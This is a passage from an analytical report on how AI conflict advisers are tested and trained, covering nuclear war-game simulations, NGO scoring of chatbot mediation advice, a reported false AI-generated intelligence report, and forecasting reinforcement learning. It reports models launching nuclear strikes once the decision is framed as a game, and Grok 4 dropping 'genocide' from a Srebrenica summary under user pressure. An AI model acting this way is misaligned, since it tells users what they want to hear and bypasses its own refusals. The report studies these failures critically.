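The paper's title recommends Japanese, and Japanese prompts did make Claude and Gemini Pro more restrained. When Alpha was losing, Japanese prompts also cut Claude Opus's launch rate from 90% to 43%. But Gemini Pro launched every time when prompted in French or Portuguese, and four other models launched in most runs whatever the language. A safer conclusion is that a test in English can overstate or understate how likely a model is to launch when prompted in another language.

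Touchent then separately varied the language of the prompt and the language in which Claude Sonnet had to reason. With an English prompt, the model launched in 93% of runs when told to reason in English and 37% when told to reason in Japanese. With a Japanese prompt, it launched in 80% of runs when told to reason in English and 7% when told to reason in Japanese. The language of the reasoning evidently mattered more than that of the prompt. But without any instruction about reasoning, the English prompt had led to launches in 40% of runs. Telling the model to write out its analysis in English therefore raised the rate by 53 points, about as much as the 56-point drop from switching the reasoning to Japanese.

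The change may be related to moral words, such as "civilians", in Claude's written reasoning. In the English runs of the third version, Claude Sonnet launched in 1 of the 13 runs where it used such words and in 11 of the 17 where it did not. Japanese reasoning included them about twice as often. Touchent suggests that Japanese text reflects more of the memory of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The experiment doesn't test this idea, and the idea wouldn't explain why French had the same effect on Claude Sonnet.

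Touchent presented the decision as a move in an academic game because several models refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike. This framing makes it hard to apply the results to real advice, because a model that would refuse the real question may still launch a strike to win a game.

GPT-5.2 took part in all three tests of nuclear decision-making. In Payne's games without a deadline, it reached the 450 level in only one of six appearances. In Touchent's game, it launched at least 93% of the time in every version and language. On the benchmark, it chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in no more than 23% of its answers. These results don't establish whether GPT-5.2 is a hawk, because each depends on the rules of the test as well as the model. None of the tests reproduces the rules under which a model would advise a real government.

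### Advice on ending a conflict

Most conflict advisers spend their time on tasks like helping a mediator prepare for talks or telling a mayor how to deal with an armed group, rather than on nuclear strikes. In 2025 the Institute for Integrated Transitions, a Barcelona-based organisation that advises on peace negotiations and political transitions, tested six chatbots on such requests about Syria, Sudan and Mexico. Its practitioners gave the answers a score out of 100, based on ten aspects of professional practice, such as whether the chatbot asked for missing information and warned about risks.

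The chatbots' average score was 27. Google's Gemini did best with 37.8, followed by Grok (32.1), ChatGPT (24.8), Mistral (23.3), Claude (22.3) and DeepSeek (20.7). The chatbots tended to give confident, detailed advice straight away, whereas a human adviser would first have asked who the client was and what they had already tried. The client's identity matters because, in Sudan, a proposal that is reasonable for a United Nations envoy to make could get a local elder killed.

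These scores come closer than any escalation rate to measuring the quality of advice. However, they reflect one organisation's idea of good practice, and following it does not guarantee peace. A score of 27 is also hard to judge without knowing what an experienced mediator would score for a reply to the same short message. The institute later reported that scores improved considerably when short additions to the prompt asked the model to follow these professional norms. Much of the problem therefore seems to lie in chatbots' default behaviour rather than their abilities, though a mayor who doesn't know what to add to the prompt would still get the default advice.

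### A false report about a Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military stating that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The military prepared to intercept it. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the episode on CNN in September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, citing four people familiar with it. According to two of them, armed personnel were preparing to board and military aircraft were already in the air. Officials then looked more closely at the report and found that a chatbot had misidentified the cargo.

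*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) relays CNN's account of how this happened. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest. The chatbot's answer reportedly drew on both public information and classified intercepts. The analyst then had AI rewrite that answer in the usual format of an intelligence report, which apparently made the claim look like the product of normal analysis.

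Many outlets carried the story, but their coverage relies on CNN's anonymous sources. Ruberry (2026), in *Experts warn of AI warfare risk*, summarised it for Semafor two days later. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* credits the analyst with finding the error, whereas the CNN passage quoted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) credits officials who examined the analyst's report more closely. The difference matters because in CNN's version the person who had used the chatbot did not catch the mistake. CNN could not find out what the ship was actually carrying, and the Pentagon did not respond to its questions. The claim that the report "almost started a war" comes from one source and depends on a guess about how China would have reacted.

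Intelligence services have made this kind of mistake without AI. In 1993 the United States accused another Chinese ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. The ship was held up for weeks before an inspection in Saudi Arabia found no such ingredients. A single near miss can't show whether analysts are wrong more often with a chatbot than without one, and nobody outside the military knows how many accurate reports analysts have written with the same tools.

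The case still shows a kind of error that the simulations don't test for. Payne, Touchent and the two benchmarks all test what a model would do given a description of a crisis, and the facts in that description are true by definition. The chatbot in this case supplied a false fact, and people drew a reasonable conclusion from it. No one has reported that it recommended boarding the ship. A model could be the most cautious adviser in every escalation test and still make this error. Gu and colleagues had found a similar weakness in language models that coded news reports.

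## Training and evaluating an AI adviser on conflict

An AI adviser could identify every ship's cargo correctly, put accurate probabilities on every war, and still give bad advice. A forecast gives the chance that something will happen, but an adviser has to tell someone with limited time and money what would change that chance in a particular country.

### From a forecast to advice

Good predictors of conflict are often impossible to change, or changing them would do little to prevent it. Infant mortality is one of the four variables in the Political Instability Task Force's model, probably because it reflects how well a state works overall. A vaccination campaign would save children and lower the model's estimate of the country's risk, but there is little reason to think it would stop a coup.

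An effect that is tiny on average can be large in a particular country. In *Not-so-average after all*, Radean and Beger (2025) fitted a logistic regression to 7,140 country-years and found an average risk of civil war onset of 1.6%. Multiplying a country's income by 2.7 lowered the estimated risk by only 0.5 percentage points on average. For Indonesia in 1950, the estimated risk was 53%, and the same rise in income lowered it by 9 points. A minister who saw only the average effect might conclude that growth hardly matters.

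The regression doesn't estimate how growth affects Indonesia in particular. It assumes that the rise in income cuts the odds of war by 30% everywhere, which takes many percentage points off a high risk and almost none off a low one. The 9 points are therefore a better summary of what the model implies for Indonesia, but they don't show that growth would have prevented a war there. Growth on that scale would also have taken decades. Indonesia had become independent only in December 1949, and being a new state, which no policy could change, multiplies the odds of war by six in this model.

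Sometimes the effect in one country has the opposite sign to the average. In another of Radean and Beger's examples, the model has three possible outcomes: little violence, government repression and civil war. The same rise in income lowers the risk of repression by 4.3 points in Madagascar in 1985 and raises it by 3.7 points in India, although the two countries were about equally poor. Radean and Beger rightly warn against advising India on the basis of the average. But the Indian figure would also mislead if an adviser reported it alone. In this model, higher income always makes little violence more likely and civil war less likely, while repression, the middle outcome, can move either way. The 3.7-point rise in the risk of repression in India must therefore come with a larger fall in the risk of civil war.

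Advice can also change the outcome it forecasts. Suppose 100 crises each carry a 40% risk of war without mediation, and an adviser forecasts 40% every time. Mediators go to all of them and halve the risk, so 20 wars follow. The adviser's Brier score is 0.20, while a rival that forecast 20% every time would score a better 0.16. If a laboratory trains its next model on these outcomes, the model will learn to predict 20%. A ministry that sees this lower forecast may then keep its mediators at home, and 40 wars would follow.

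One proposed remedy is to ask the adviser for two probabilities, one if the mediators go and one if they don't. These forecasts are hard to test because the mediators either go or don't, so only one of the two can be compared with what happens. An agency that can choose at random where to intervene, as researchers did with towns in Liberia, can check such forecasts on average, but this isn't possible for a crisis between two presidents.

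### What to train on

A laboratory that wants to build a conflict adviser can draw on several kinds of material, each with its own distortions.

| Training material | What a model can learn | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Event data | How often ceasefires fail, and how fast risk falls after a war | Heavy press coverage looks like heavy violence, and motives are missing |
| Case histories | What each side believed and in what order things happened | The authors knew the ending, and crises that came to nothing seldom get a book |
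| Local-language sources | What slogans, slurs, customs and titles mean | Censors shape what people publish, and many people hide their views |
| Reward for accurate forecasts | How confident to be | A bad argument earns full marks if the answer is right |

Giving a model event data when it answers probably makes more sense than relying on it to memorize them in training. GPT-4 retained little from its training about which months of recent wars were violent. But current figures do not guarantee a better forecast, since three months of event counts made GPT-4o's forecasts worse overall.

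A laboratory could cut off each case history before the outcome and ask the model what happened next. The laboratory would need to include crises that ended quietly, in roughly their true proportion. A model trained on 50 crises that led to war and 50 that didn't would learn that half of all crises end in war. This too is a proposal, and regional specialists would have to do a lot of work to find the quiet crises.

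The evidence that models need to know local language is better. Kryshtal (2026), in *Can AI Make Conflicts Worse?*, tested nine configurations of commercial models in 90 short conversations about conflicts and counted how often their answers would mislead people or deepen divisions. Some conversations contained ethnic slurs. In one, a user preparing a medical needs assessment in Myanmar wrote that "kalar communities" were demanding special treatment, using a slur for the Rohingya. xAI's Grok 4 did not object, and described Rohingya identity as a point of contention. It failed 60% of the conversations with coded language, while the best models failed none, so models can evidently learn these words.

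More text about a conflict doesn't necessarily improve a model's scores on it. Kryshtal found the worst average scores on Israel–Palestine and Russia–Ukraine, which are among the most heavily covered conflicts, and some of the best on Rwanda and its neighbours. One possible reason is that heavy coverage includes a lot of partisan writing.

Models failed most when users pressed for "balance" on atrocities for which courts had already assigned responsibility. Five of the nine configurations failed in 80% to 100% of these conversations. Grok 4 agreed to remove the word "genocide" from the title of a summary about Srebrenica and to present the legal finding as one interpretation among several. Kryshtal suggests that training models to please users may be one cause, but did not test this. Before February 2022, officials increasingly told Vladimir Putin what he wanted to hear, and a model that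 changes its answers when users press it could do the same for every ministry that uses it.

Kryshtal's ranking of the models is less certain. Claude Sonnet 4 judged the conversations and was also one of the models tested. The reported agreement of 0.81 is between five runs of that judge, although two peacebuilding practitioners scored a sample to calibrate the criteria. Each type of conversation had only 15 examples per configuration. GPT-4o-mini's failure rate rose from 13% to 100% under pressure for balance, an increase too large to dismiss on these grounds, but a gap of a few points between two models is little evidence that one is better.

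### Rewarding accurate forecasts

The most direct way to train a forecaster is to have it answer a question several times, wait for the outcome, and reinforce the answers that scored best. *Future-as-Label* (2026) describes a version in which the model reasons about each event four times and ends each attempt with a probability between 0.1% and 99.9%. Each attempt's reward is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. Without the limits, a forecast of 0% for a war that broke out would bring an infinite penalty. Training then makes the above-average attempts more likely.

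This method works to some extent. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) reports a Brier score of 0.190 for an ensemble of seven training runs, significantly better than the scores of much larger models on the same questions. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) reports a typical gain of 5–10% of the Brier score, but also that long training can push forecasts towards 0% or 100%.

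Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, worked out how a standard training step can distort probabilities. Suppose that the true risk of a war is 10% and the model's answers vary between 9% and 11%. If war breaks out, the answer of 11% has the better Brier score by 0.036. If peace holds, the answer of 9% is better by 0.004. Since war happens one time in ten, the two effects cancel out:

0.1 × 0.036 = 0.9 × 0.004

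The model therefore stays near 10%, as it should. But a common training method divides the scores on each question by their spread, which gives the two gaps equal weight. Because the lower answer scores better nine times out of ten, the forecast then drifts towards zero.

A test that only counts right and wrong answers would not reveal this damage, because the model's most likely answer is still peace. Ye and colleagues found that the step made the probabilities worse but left accuracy largely unchanged. Leaving out the step is one of the few design choices here supported by both a mathematical argument and experiments.

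Ye and colleagues also had their model forecast each event at several dates, searching the news available on each date. On 230 events from March to May 2026, its Brier score improved from 0.731 to 0.626. The score adds up the errors over all possible answers, and these questions often had more than two. Giving every answer an equal chance would have scored 0.771. The researchers also swapped the evidence that the trained and untrained models had found. This showed that training had improved both how the model searched for evidence and how it used it, and these skills are worth testing separately in any adviser.

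Another result shows why a baseline is essential. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) trained a small open model on 2,113 questions from the betting site Polymarket and tested it on 265 others. They present its score of 0.254 as beating the frontier because Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.256. But answering 50% to every question would have done better, scoring 0.250, and the market's own prices scored 0.189. Training did reduce the model's average calibration error by 31%.

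One published transcript shows how a poor analysis can earn a good score. The question, dated 11 June 2026, was whether Donald Trump would have a diplomatic meeting with Iran by the end of the month. The model looked up Trump's withdrawal from the nuclear agreement in 2018 and his positions in the 2024 campaign. In its notes, it still listed what he might do "if elected" as an uncertainty and did not mention the war that had begun in February. It gave a probability of 20%, and because the meeting didn't happen, it received a nearly perfect Brier score of 0.04. Rewarding this answer in training would also reward the search that led to it.

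The choice of questions also affects what a model learns. Afifi and colleagues used only questions on which people had bet at least $5,000 and which the market priced between 10% and 90%. In a country that has been quiet for ten years, the risk of conflict breaking out in a given month is about 0.2%, so a question about it would never qualify. Training on such questions therefore leaves out the outbreaks that are hardest to predict. A laboratory could instead write the same monthly questions for every country. *FutureWorld* (2026) describes training on a live stream of questions, which would also prevent leakage.

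It is tempting to give extra reward for catching a war, but this would distort the probabilities. If an error on a war counts ten times as much as an error on peace, the best answer to a true risk of 2% is:

(10 × 0.02) / (10 × 0.02 + 0.98) = 17%

It is safer to give more weight to all questions about quiet countries, whether or not war breaks out there. The model then learns more from them and still scores best by giving its true estimate.

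### Tests for separate tasks

In *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap*, Pozniak and Sania (2026) screened 79,954 papers, mostly by title and abstract, for research that tests AI on foreign policy. They found 12, of which five dealt with real-world foreign policy and seven with games such as Diplomacy and Civilization.

Such tests are scarce, but the true number is higher than five. The five do not include the 400 expert-written scenarios of Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues' *Critical Foreign Policy Decision (CFPD) Benchmark*, which Pozniak and Sania cite elsewhere in their paper. They also checked 500 of the papers their search had excluded and found no relevant ones. Even if those 500 were a random sample, a few hundred relevant papers could still be among the roughly 78,600 they excluded.

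Pozniak and Sania propose testing a model on limited tasks taken from real work instead of asking whether it is good at foreign policy. Their examples are mapping the actors in a dispute, detecting signs of escalation, generating options, reviewing draft language and tracking compliance with an agreement. A person would stay responsible for combining the results. They also want to compare staff working alone, the model alone and staff using the model. This is a research agenda, and they have not yet shown that doing well on these tasks leads to better decisions.

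Forecasting is the easiest of an adviser's tasks to score. The developer should deposit the adviser's forecasts with an outsider before each month begins, then compare all of them with the base rate and the no-change baseline. The developer should also score forecasts of conflict onsets separately, and do the same for forecasts about countries that get little press coverage.

A year of live forecasts will include too few onsets of war to separate a good model from a lucky one. If 100 countries have been at peace for ten years and each has a monthly risk of 0.2%, there will be two or three onsets in that year, and by the end of it the laboratory will have replaced the model. Keeping old versions running and testing districts as well as countries would help, but a claim that a new model can predict new wars will remain unproven for years.

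**Decisions.** An adviser's predictions about what leaders will do can be checked against the choices people make in experiments. In *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o simulate three foreign-policy experiments that other researchers had already run with people. One tests whether people take more risks when the options are described in terms of lives lost instead of lives saved. In group versions, the participants deliberated as equals or advised a leader. The simulated and human effects went in the same direction in five of six group comparisons, though random guessing would do at least that well 11% of the time.

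Zhu and colleagues also tested whether the model could predict which kinds of people respond most strongly. It agreed with the human results in 91 of 108 comparisons, but in all 91, both showed no significant difference. Predicting no difference every time would have agreed with the human results in 102. The human results had been public since 2022, so GPT-4o's training data may have included them. A stricter test would record the adviser's predictions before experienced officials play a new scenario.

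Only people who know a country can judge whether an analysis of it makes sense, and they often disagree. In *The Case for "Thick Evaluations" of Cultural Representation in AI*, Qadri, Díaz and colleagues (2025) asked 37 people in India, Pakistan and Sri Lanka to judge AI-generated images of their own cultures, first alone and then in workshops. Besides plain errors, the participants noticed what was missing, whether details belonged to their particular community, whether the parts fitted together, and what the picture implied. One Pakistani participant objected to an image of women wearing jewellery at the Press Club, where women go to protest, because they looked as if they had come for a picnic.

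Extending this method to conflict analysis is a proposal, but its categories apply there fairly well. An analysis of a militia could have every date right and still leave out the land dispute its members care about, describe the militia in terms that fit a different clan, or call it by a name only its enemies use.

Qadri and colleagues also show why a rubric (a written list of criteria) can't capture everything. Some participants could say only that "there's a vibe". Others disagreed about whether pictures of Pakistan should show its electricity poles, and one said ambassadors would want them left out. Conflict evaluators should therefore publish their rubric, say who the experts are, and report each expert's scores and reasons separately, because an average would hide a warning from the only expert who knows the district in question.

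A rubric can greatly influence how chatbots score on conflict advice. In Freeman and Bussemaker's *AI on the Frontline* (2025), chatbots averaged 27 out of 100. The follow-up, Bussemaker and Freeman's *Improving AI Conflict Resolution Capacities* (2025), put the scoring criteria into the prompt as instructions, and the average rose to 44. ChatGPT's score rose from 25 to 60. The answers did become more careful, but a higher score was to be expected when the prompt described what the judges were looking for.

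In the follow-up, the judges also graded only the first reply, even though the instructions told the models to find out about the user and the conflict before advising. Claude and Gemini each did so in one scenario and scored lower on other criteria as a result. A test of advice needs several turns, so that a model can ask a question and use the answer. Bussemaker and Freeman also tried using language models as graders and found them far too generous, which is another reason to treat Kryshtal's automated scores with caution.

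IFIT's *AI Conflict Resolution Advice Has Improved but is Still Failing* (2026) reports that when the institute repeated its original test a year later, the average score had risen from 27 to 37, but no model reached the pass mark of 50. Yet a few months earlier, four leading models had passed the US Army War College's oral exam in strategy. *Can AI Pass the US Army War College?* (Boyce, Nagl and Wheaton, 2026) reports average grades from B+ to A. The examiners knew they were grading AI, and their comments ranged from "barely passing" to "among the best students I've seen in five years".

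The two results are compatible because the tests measure different things. The War College expects a student to answer a question with theories and examples, while the institute expects an adviser to find out first who is asking. A ministry that relied on the exam alone could buy a model that cites theories and examples well but gives confident advice without finding out who is asking.

### A ceasefire in Orvania

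Suppose the government of Orvania, a fictional country, signed a ceasefire with northern rebels in March. In April a foreign ministry asks its AI adviser whether the ceasefire will last until October, and whether to pay for 20,000 displaced people to return to the Sel valley in time for planting. The adviser gives the ceasefire a 70% chance of lasting and recommends paying for the return.

This is bad advice. Since the war emptied the valley, other families have farmed it, many of them with sons in the rebel army. If the owners come back at planting time, the two groups will fight over the fields, and commanders on both sides will send men to help. But the adviser could still pass every test:

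| Test | What the examiners look for | How the adviser passes |
|---|---|---|
| Live forecasts | Calibration, and a better Brier score than the base rate | About 70% of the ceasefires it rates at 70% last. Few of them involved a mass return at planting time. |
| Actor map | Full coverage, with sources | It lists everyone who signed the ceasefire or appears in the news. The new farmers did neither, and the examiners' answer key comes from the same documents. |
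| Signs of escalation | Few false alarms | It reports troop movements accurately. Quarrels over fields don't enter the event data until somebody dies. |
| Predicted decisions | Agreement with human players | It predicts that the rebel leader will welcome the return, as the players did. He welcomes it because he expects a clash that will bring him recruits. |
| Options | Honest trade-offs and a peaceful alternative | It offers three peaceful ways to organise the return this spring, with the costs of each. It does not suggest waiting until after the harvest. |
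| Draft language | Correct citations and warnings about vague wording | It changes "return to their homes" to "return to their registered addresses". The negotiators had kept the wording vague because the register dates from before the war. |
| Expert panel | An average of at least 6 out of 10 | Five experts from the capital give it 8 and the only one from the valley gives it 2, for an average of 7. |
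| Compliance | Consistent reports of violations | It correctly reports that neither army has broken the ceasefire. The first people to shoot are farmers, who never signed it. |

The adviser could do well on the forecast test without cheating, because the test didn't measure how its recommendation would change the forecast. If the ministry had requested one probability with the return and one without, the adviser would at least have had to consider what the return might do, though it might still have given 70% for both. Only the expert from the valley could have corrected it, so the ministry should have read that expert's reasons before looking at the average.

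A test of the whole process would come closer to what the ministry needs. Some of its staff would write a recommendation with the adviser and some without it, and experts would compare the results without knowing which staff had used it. This would show whether the adviser improves the ministry's work, but the experts would still miss the problem if none of them knew the valley.

### Significant results and high scores

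For decades, conflict researchers collected statistically significant variables, many of which turned out to predict little. A laboratory that rewards high benchmark scores runs a similar risk. In both cases people measure something easier than what they want, and anyone who tries enough versions will eventually get a good result. Putting the rubric in the prompt raised the institute's scores, and Afifi and colleagues' model ranked first in its comparison but did no better than a constant answer of 50%.

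Sometimes the two habits occur together. Boyce and colleagues report that Claude's lead at the War College was significant at p < .001. Their analysis treats 57 grades as separate observations, but they came from eight examiners on three panels, who graded each performance in three categories. An examiner who liked an answer probably raised all three grades, so the p-value overstates the strength of the evidence.

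The parallel with p-values is weakest for live forecasts. A p-value does not measure predictive accuracy, so researchers could keep publishing significant results without learning how badly their models forecast. A Brier score on future events measures that accuracy directly, and a laboratory that improves its score honestly on a fair set of questions has built a better forecaster. The parallel is much closer for rubrics and simulated crises, because a model can score well on them without helping anyone prevent a war.

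The laboratory's problem is worse in one respect. A scholar looking for a significant result could try many regressions without changing the countries in the data, whereas training repeatedly changes the model itself towards whatever earns the reward. A small flaw in the score, such as dividing it by its spread, can therefore affect every forecast the model makes.

An AI adviser is also harder for outsiders to check than a statistical model. Ward and colleagues could test Fearon and Laitin's model on later years because the variables and data were public. A ministry's conversations with its AI adviser are usually private, and the laboratory may withdraw the adviser's model within a year. Pozniak and Sania suggest giving outside reviewers access to sensitive tests in secure settings. They also acknowledge that better tests could help governments build systems for coercion and deception, so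 someone would have to decide which governments may use the tests.
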